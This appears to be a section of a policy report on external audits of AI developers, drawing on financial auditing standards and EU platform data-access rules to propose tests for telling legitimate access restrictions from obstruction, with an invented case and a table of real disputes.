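Under *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), issued by the Irish regulator IAASA, an auditor who discovers a serious restriction first asks management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor normally tells the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere before resorting to a disclaimer. For example, if management won't let the auditor ask a customer whether it owes €5 million, the auditor might check whether the customer has since paid.

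If the other evidence is good enough, the auditor still gives a clean opinion. This protects companies from auditors who insist on one particular document when another would do. It could protect AI developers too. An evaluator who can't read messages between engineers may still be able to find out from a monitor's logs whether the monitor was switched off. If the evaluator also needs to find out whether the engineers knew, the logs won't be enough.

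The auditing standard sets no fixed time limit like the arms inspectors' 108 hours. A delay matters if the auditor still lacks the evidence when it has to give its opinion. The auditor doesn't need to prove bad faith, because its opinion depends on what evidence is missing, whether management blocked access, the authorities seized the records, or the company appointed the auditor too late to watch staff count the stock.

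The cause of a restriction still matters in other ways. If management imposed it, the auditor may suspect fraud or reconsider working for the company. AI evaluators often can't tell why a developer withheld something, so it would help them to report the gap immediately and leave the question of obstruction to someone with more information.

#### When an auditor should decline

Some restrictions are obvious before the work begins. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 210* (2026) requires management to agree in advance to provide all the relevant information it knows of, any further information the auditor asks for, and unrestricted access to staff. If the proposed terms would force the auditor to disclaim an opinion, the auditor must turn down the audit unless the law requires them to accept.

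The company can't easily weaken the terms later either. If management asks for a less thorough examination partway through, the auditor may agree only if there is a reasonable justification. If there isn't, and management won't let the original audit continue, the auditor must withdraw where the law allows and determine whether it has to inform the owners or a regulator.

Few AI evaluators could insist on all this today. If they all turned down restricted work, the public would also not learn about the vulnerabilities that narrow assessments find. But the Irish rule only forbids an auditor from accepting such work as an audit. An AI evaluator that doesn't expect to reach an overall conclusion could still accept a limited job and call it a technical test, so that the developer doesn't get the more impressive label of an audit.

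#### Does the accounting comparison work?

Accountants have agreed standards for measuring profits and debts, while AI evaluators have few agreed measures of risk. IAASA makes suitable criteria a condition for accepting an audit so that different auditors can judge the same thing reasonably consistently. METR and Anthropic disagreed about how close the same models were to a warning threshold that Anthropic had written.

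The thresholds are harder to apply for the same reason. A joint venture that holds 92% of a company's net assets is clearly important, but an AI system that accounts for 2% of a developer's internal use might pose most of the risk, for example if it is the only one with access to the training code. The evaluator has to judge how much the missing logs matter without a common unit like the euro.

Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing when they tie an auditor's confidence to its access. Cotra objects that the science is still too young for this. That is a strong objection to a clean opinion that a model is "safe", but a much weaker one to auditing's rules on missing evidence, because an evaluator doesn't need an agreed measure of safety to report that it never received the logs.

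A more practical difference is that a bad opinion usually has more serious consequences in a financial audit than in a voluntary AI audit. Many companies are legally required to have their accounts audited, and a bank may refuse a loan if the auditor declines to give an opinion (a disclaimer). Auditors may also have a legal right to evidence. AUASB's *ASA 210*, the Australian standard, notes that company officers must by law give the auditor access to the books, so restricting access may be illegal. If an AI evaluator publishes a disclaimer after a voluntary audit, the developer can usually release the model anyway.

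### Platform data: two grounds and a counter-offer

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines so they can study risks such as the spread of illegal content. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator, describes two routes. Researchers who want publicly accessible data, such as public posts, apply directly to the platform. For other data, a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator vets the researchers and then sends the platform a request with a deadline.

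Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request for research data. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or offer different data that would be good enough for the research. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

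Suppose a coordinator asks a platform on 1 June for records of how it ranked posts during an election. The platform fears that a download would reveal its ranking formula. By 16 June, it has to explain this concern and propose an alternative, such as a secure room where researchers can analyse the records but not copy them. The coordinator must decide by 1 July. The platform can't object on the grounds that the researchers have criticised it, the study might embarrass it, or collecting the data is tedious.

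The trade secrets ground for objecting is broad, like the intellectual property exception in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. But a platform has less opportunity to abuse it, because the coordinator decides whether the objection is valid and whether the alternative is good enough. The coordinator also vets the researchers, so the platform doesn't choose who studies it.

#### Enforcement so far

The route for vetted researchers opened only on 29 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025), after the Commission adopted the detailed procedures. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* describes a meeting at which the Commission and national coordinators discussed the first requests with platforms.

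The enforcement cases known by the end of 2025 concerned public data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get such data. In December, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers proper access to public data. No penalty for misusing the 15-day objection appears to be on record, so it is unclear how strictly regulators will interpret the trade-secret ground.

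The X case also took almost two years from the opening of formal proceedings to the fine. This was slow for researchers, but many of the posts they wanted to study still existed. In two years, an AI developer could release several generations of models and retire the one an evaluator had asked to test.

#### Would the same rule work for AI?

Even the 15-day periods are too long for testing before a release. If the developer objects on day 15 and the regulator decides on day 30, the dispute has lasted longer than the EU code's four weeks of testing. An AI version would need periods of a few days, and the developer would have to provide everything it doesn't object to providing in the meantime. Otherwise, an objection to one document could delay the whole audit.

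The platform rules also cover data, whereas AI evaluators often need to run a model, change its settings and try again. A good substitute for that is harder to propose. If a developer offers only its own test results, the evaluator can check the calculations but can't run tests the developer overlooked. Supervised access to the model on the developer's computers would be a much closer substitute.

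A contract could, without any new law, give a developer two working days to object to a request and require it to propose a substitute that would still answer the evaluator's question. The contract would also need to name someone outside both organisations to settle disagreements quickly, because a developer that judges its own objections will usually rule in its own favour.

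## How can legitimate scoping be told from obstruction?

A contract can name someone to settle disputes over access, but that person still needs criteria for deciding them. No law or standard provides these for AI audits in general. This report draws the eight questions below from the reasons developers can defend and the rules that drug inspectors, arms inspectors, accountants and platform regulators already use. No regulator has adopted the questions as a set, and people could reasonably weigh them differently.

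The questions apply to restrictions on an audit, not to a narrow scope that both sides agreed on at the start. But a developer that shortens the auditors' agreed list of questions after work has begun is restricting the audit, even if it calls the change something else.

| Question | An answer that helps the developer | An answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific, recognised reason? | "Your server runs login software with a known hole" | "We have concerns about security" |
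| Is this the least restrictive way to serve it? | Evaluators may read the training data on a company laptop | No outsider may see the training data |
| Is there an end date? | Access resumes on 15 May if the repair passes a test | Access resumes when the developer feels ready |
| Does the developer offer a substitute? | 500 transcripts that the evaluator draws at random | 500 transcripts that the developer picks |
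| Does its own use or release wait too? | It stops its own tests of the same kind | Its staff carry on and the release date stands |
| Would the restriction stand whatever the audit found? | The contract lists in advance what the developer may remove | The developer decides after reading the results |
| May the evaluator disclose it? | The report can say that the June logs were missing | The contract makes the restriction itself confidential |
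| Can someone other than the developer review it? | A person both sides chose can look at the evidence | Only the manager who refused can reconsider |

### Which failures are decisive

Three failures are decisive if the restriction also keeps the evaluator from answering the audit's question.

One sign of obstruction is that the developer has no recognised reason for a restriction. Protecting third parties, model weights, trade secrets or users' data can justify one, and so can a binding legal order, but avoiding embarrassment can't. A developer that can't give its reason publicly can usually give it in confidence to the evaluator or to someone both sides trust. If it doesn't give its reason even in confidence, nobody has grounds to accept the restriction.

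Another sign of obstruction is that the developer refuses, without explanation, a narrower measure that would protect the same thing. The evaluator should propose the measure first, because the developer may not have thought of it.

The last sign of obstruction is a restriction that depends on the audit's result. Suppose a draft report contains ten passages about how a monitor works, eight flattering and two critical, and the developer removes only the two critical ones as trade secrets. If all ten reveal the same kind of detail, secrecy can't explain why only those two were removed. Comparing the removed passages with the rest is useful because a ban on removing unfavourable findings is hard to enforce. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

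The other failures usually raise suspicion without proving obstruction. A developer may be unable to set an end date in the first days of an emergency, and some evidence has no good substitute. A developer may also have reason to keep using its model while delaying a test, if the test would switch off safeguards that normally stay on. But pausing only the model's release does little to justify continued internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise during internal use, often long before release.

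The lack of an outside reviewer is weak evidence about any one developer, because most voluntary audits don't have one. A ban on disclosing the restriction is more serious, because readers of the audit report can't tell what is missing. They shouldn't rely on the report, even though the ban doesn't show that the restriction is unjustified.

A developer that fails a decisive test is obstructing the audit, even if it does well on the others. For example, a developer that invents its reason for a delay or condition is obstructing the audit even if it sets an end date and offers a substitute.

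### Objections to how an audit is run

A developer's valid objection to an audit does not always justify stopping it. The right response to most procedural objections is to fix the problem with the audit.

**Conflict of interest.** If a member of an evaluator's team owns shares in a rival developer, the evaluator can replace that person. Transluce agreed to let OpenAI screen its staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before they started work. The developer should apply the same standard to people who might favour it. If it rejects evaluators with ties to its rivals but accepts those with ties to itself, it is using conflicts of interest as a pretext. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

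**Competence.** The Frontier Model Forum points out that few people combine skill in drawing out a model's capabilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Chiodo goes further, saying that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team because it can't audit a role it lacks. Few evaluators could meet that standard for a whole company. But if the team lacks a biologist, that is a reason to hire one or leave biology out of the audit. The evaluator can do either only if the developer says which skill is missing.

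**Excess scope.** A developer can fairly ask how a request relates to the audit's question. According to UK AISI's summary of its guidance, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to determine first what is relevant to a decision. If an evaluator studying cyber-attacks can't explain why it wants the company's sales forecasts, the developer can refuse to provide them, but it shouldn't withhold everything else while the two sides argue about one item.

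**Burden.** Repeating all of a developer's tests takes a lot of staff time and computing power. The Forum says assessors more commonly repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, which is a sensible substitute. A developer that complains of the burden should also estimate it, so that the evaluator knows how much to cut. If the developer says a set of logs would take an engineer three weeks to assemble, for example, the evaluator can ask for a random tenth of them.

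**Lack of authority.** A developer may object that an evaluator has no right to the access requested. Nobody has a general right to inspect a company, so this objection is decisive if the evaluator has no law, contract or promise to rely on. It fails if the developer signed a contract that covers the request. An employee may also refuse because they aren't allowed to hand over a file. They should then say who can authorise it, or the evaluator may spend a week asking the wrong people.

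### Why early objections deserve more weight

A developer that wants a problem fixed has good reason to mention it while there is time to fix it, but one that wants the audit to fail does better by waiting. Suppose the release is on 1 June. If the developer objects to a team member on 1 April, the evaluator has two months to find a replacement, but if it objects on 28 May, the evaluator may have to finish without that person's expertise. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that test methods are best reviewed early, while people can still change the design.

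Whether an objection is prompt depends on how long the developer had known about the problem, or could easily have known, before raising it. An objection on 28 May is prompt if the evaluator hired a rival's engineer the day before. But if the engineer's name was on a staff list that the developer received in March, the developer should explain why it waited.

The evaluator can't ignore an objection just because the developer raised it late. The objection may still be correct, and a security hole is no less dangerous for being reported late. But the developer should bear the consequences of the delay, for example by moving the release back by the number of days it waited to object. This would also remove most of the advantage of waiting.

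Early objections can also be insincere. A developer could raise 20 of them in April to exhaust a small non-profit before the audit starts. This tactic takes more work if the developer must give a reason for each objection and propose a substitute.

### Why intent is hard to read

An evaluator may be refused logs because a lawyer fears a lawsuit, a security engineer fears a leak and a product manager doesn't want to miss a deadline. All three may be sincere, so the refusal alone doesn't prove that the company intends to hide something. Terms that would let it hide something don't prove intent either. According to thezvi, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired said that its November terms make it easy for the company to hide things. That is a good criticism of the terms, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has used them to hide anything.

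In separate papers from 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who know the quality of their product and can prove it. In these models, buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news.

Suppose every developer's model has a safety score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally common, and a developer can have an evaluator confirm its score at no cost. If customers assume that developers that refuse average 50, every developer above 50 gains by letting the evaluator in. Those that still refuse are then all below 50 and average 25, so every developer above 25 also gains by letting the evaluator in. This continues until only the worst developers refuse.

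The argument weakens if some honest developers can't let the evaluator in. Suppose a quarter of all developers have a genuine secret that prevents it, whatever their score. The process then stops at a score of about 33. Developers that are free to confirm their scores do so if they score above 33. The rest stay silent, and the evaluator can't tell them from developers with a genuine secret. Half of the silent developers have a genuine secret and average 50, while the other half are hiding a low score and average about 17. Together they average 33, so silence is still evidence of a low score, but an evaluator who accused every silent developer of hiding one would be wrong half the time.

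A developer's silence is a worse sign when few developers have genuine secrets. If only 1% have one, the silent developers average about 9. An evaluator should therefore infer little from a refusal to hand over training methods, since almost every developer has reason to protect them. A refusal to say how many times a monitor failed last month should count for much more.

Real developers also differ from the sellers in these models in that they may not know how safe their own systems are, so a developer can refuse an audit without having bad news to hide.

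**Repeated conduct** can provide more evidence than a single refusal. In the earlier example, developers with a serious problem are one and a half times as likely to refuse a request as those without one, so one refusal raises the chance of a problem from 30% to 39%. Three refusals of different requests raise it to 59% if each is a separate decision. If all three follow from one company policy, they count as little more than one refusal, and the chance stays near 39%.

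Granted requests are also evidence about whether a developer is obstructing an audit. With the same figures, one granted request cancels out one refusal, so an evaluator that publishes five refusals but omits the 50 requests the developer granted misleads its readers.

A developer's objections to an audit are most suspicious when a new one appears each time the evaluator resolves the last. A developer worried about the evaluator's security should be satisfied once the evaluator fixes it. If the developer then raises a conflict of interest, and after that a scheduling problem, its stated reasons are probably not the real ones.

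### An invented case: ten days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. From 22 to 31 May, an evaluator is due to use its own servers to test a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The evaluator plans 150 runs a day, or 1,500 in total. The developer approved the evaluator's security on 20 April.

At 9 am on 22 May, the developer suspends access and gives a specific and serious reason. It says the evaluator's server runs remote-login software with a known security flaw, so an intruder could use the evaluator's account to reach a model that answers any request.

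By 11 am, the evaluator has confirmed the hole and asked when the developer found it. The answer is 14 May. The developer's eight days of silence are suspicious, but the suspension is still justified because the hole is real.

At 3 pm, the evaluator asks to work on company laptops at the developer's office. The developer now gives a date when the laptops will be ready, 25 May, and sends its internal test reports as a substitute until then.

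The evaluator repairs the server on 23 May. On the afternoon of 24 May, a security firm named in the contract confirms the repair and finds no sign of an intruder, so the developer's original reason no longer applies.

If the developer restores access on the morning of 25 May, the evaluator has seven days left, enough for 1,050 runs. Its chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.2% of runs is 88%, compared with 95% for the full audit. The developer should also move the release to 4 June, since it could have reported the hole on 14 May. Even if the developer doesn't move the release, the evaluator can still learn a good deal and report the three lost days.

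But suppose on 25 May the developer announces a review of the evaluator's "overall security culture". It names no weakness, sets no date and withdraws the laptops without saying why. Its own staff keep testing the same version, and the release is still set for 1 June. The developer no longer has a specific reason for its objection, and it has refused a narrower measure it had already accepted. The objection was legitimate on 22 May but is now obstruction, even if no one at the company is trying to hide anything.

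On 26 May, the evaluator complains to the board committee responsible for safety. If the committee gets access restored on 29 May, the evaluator has time for 450 runs and a 59% chance of catching the failure. If the committee does nothing, the evaluator should tell the developer that it can't reach a conclusion and, where its contract allows, publish the dates and reasons.

This judgement could change if the developer had learned on 25 May that someone was selling the evaluator's passwords, and the police had asked it to keep quiet. The developer could then show that evidence to the security firm, which could tell the evaluator that the delay was justified without explaining why.

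### Applying the questions to real cases

| Case | In the developer's favour | Against it | Verdict on the public facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's summer pause of outside cyber tests | A real danger to third parties; it stopped its own cyber tests too | No published date or conditions until the pause was over | Justified, but poorly announced |
| UK AISI's missed test of Mythos 5.1 | Possible pressure from the US government | No explanation to the institute; the US release went ahead | Open |
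| OpenAI's records for the Hugging Face investigation | A plausible burden; it later supplied most of the records | No delivery date at first; OpenAI chose the first transcripts | A badly handled delay, but probably not obstruction |
| The review of OpenAI's monitoring by METR and Redwood Research | Deep access; the evaluators found serious flaws | They couldn't disclose redactions | Not obstruction, but the ban is hard to defend |
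| Transluce's assessment at OpenAI | Transluce may report refusals and appeal them | No publication of results on internal-only models | Legitimate scoping so far |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Chen says that Apollo can ask for more | Apollo says that its access is too narrow for its task | Open |

The UK case could depend on whether a government request covered Mythos 5.1 and whether Anthropic could have refused it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and the timing matters. If OpenAI did this after Apollo had agreed to assess the four claims, it restricted the audit. If Apollo knew from the start that the first stage covered one training run, the scope may be too small, but OpenAI hasn't cut back what was agreed.

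The monitoring review ended on 11 August, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times dates the public account to 22 October, ten weeks later. OpenAI had a good reason to wait until it had repaired the flaws, since attackers could have used the details. It told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether ten weeks was too long without knowing when it made the last repair.

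### What an evaluator can do

An evaluator should at least state the limits of its evaluation. SecureBio also promises to report how long it had access to a model and how any shortage of time probably affected its judgement of the risk. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants readers to be able to assess an evaluation's quality and limits, and other evaluators to be able to repeat it where feasible. An evaluator who writes only "Our access was limited" helps with neither. It is much better to write "We had no logs for June, so we can't say whether the monitor was working that month."

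If the missing evidence could change the conclusion, the evaluator should decline to give one, much as a financial auditor does. It doesn't have to accuse the developer of anything, but it should say what evidence it needed so that the developer can supply it later or another evaluator can ask for it.

Withdrawing is more drastic, because the evaluator gives up whatever it could still have learned. It makes sense if the developer seems likely to advertise the evaluator's name more widely than its findings, or if the test isn't safe. SecureBio reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation when protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate. An evaluator that withdraws may still have to keep its reasons secret, so before signing an agreement it should negotiate the right to explain a withdrawal.

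Going public during an audit can damage negotiations that might have succeeded, so the evaluator should normally complain privately first and give the developer a few days to respond. The evaluator has less reason to wait if the release is imminent or the developer is already misdescribing the audit. The complaint should name the refused request and give the date and the developer's reply. Apollo's December complaint did not name the request.

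Evaluators should also keep a log of every request, with its purpose, date and answer. Infobae reports that Apollo already has to keep a record of its formal conversations at OpenAI, so a log of requests would add little work. Evaluators should make requests early, accept a substitute that would answer the question, and fix faults in their own security. An evaluator that leaves half of its 20 days unused can't blame the developer for a limited report.

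Auditors should also let the developer check the facts before publication, and should correct their own mistakes afterwards. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its opinion. Corrections are especially important after an accusation of obstruction, because the company can lose customers even if the accusation later turns out to be false.

### A referee or default terms

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce provides a limited form of review. Transluce first raises disagreements over access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, directly if necessary. The committee receives the complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers can't keep the results from it. But the committee is part of the organisation under examination, and Transluce's announcement doesn't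 say that the committee can order OpenAI to grant access.

A more neutral referee would be someone both sides chose before the audit and cleared to see confidential material. The referee would only have to judge whether the developer's reason is real and whether a narrower restriction would serve it, not whether the model is safe. This review should take two or three days.

Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for some salary disputes, could keep the process short. Each side submits one proposal, and the referee must pick one. An evaluator that demands copies of 20,000 transcripts, or a developer that offers 50 of its own choosing, risks losing to a more reasonable proposal. Both would do better to propose something like letting the evaluator read 2,000 random transcripts on a company laptop.

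The main difficulties are finding a referee who has the expertise but no ties to either side, and paying for one. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. The proposed fund would pay evaluators, but a similar one could also pay referees. Since the Forum represents the developers, someone else would have to choose who gets the money.

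Default terms could prevent some disputes. They would apply to every audit unless the two sides agreed on something else and published the difference. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for being able to dictate different terms to each of its four assessors. Different audits need different access, but shared defaults would let readers see what each evaluator had given up. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard could serve as the default for reporting, since SecureBio has adopted it and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

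As long as access is voluntary, developers may respond to strict rules by inviting no auditors, which is a serious objection to such rules. Suppose audits catch 30% of serious problems on today's terms and would catch 60% on strict terms. The strict rules then help only if more than half of the developers with serious problems still agree to an audit, and those developers have the most reason to refuse.

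Some rules are more likely than others to drive developers away from voluntary audits, though. OpenAI has already agreed to let Transluce report which requests OpenAI declined, so a rule requiring that would probably deter far fewer developers than one giving every evaluator all internal messages. Voluntary standards could therefore begin by requiring a written reason for each refusal and letting evaluators report it. Rights to the most sensitive material are better suited to legislation, because a developer can turn down a voluntary audit but can't easily leave a large market to avoid a compulsory one.
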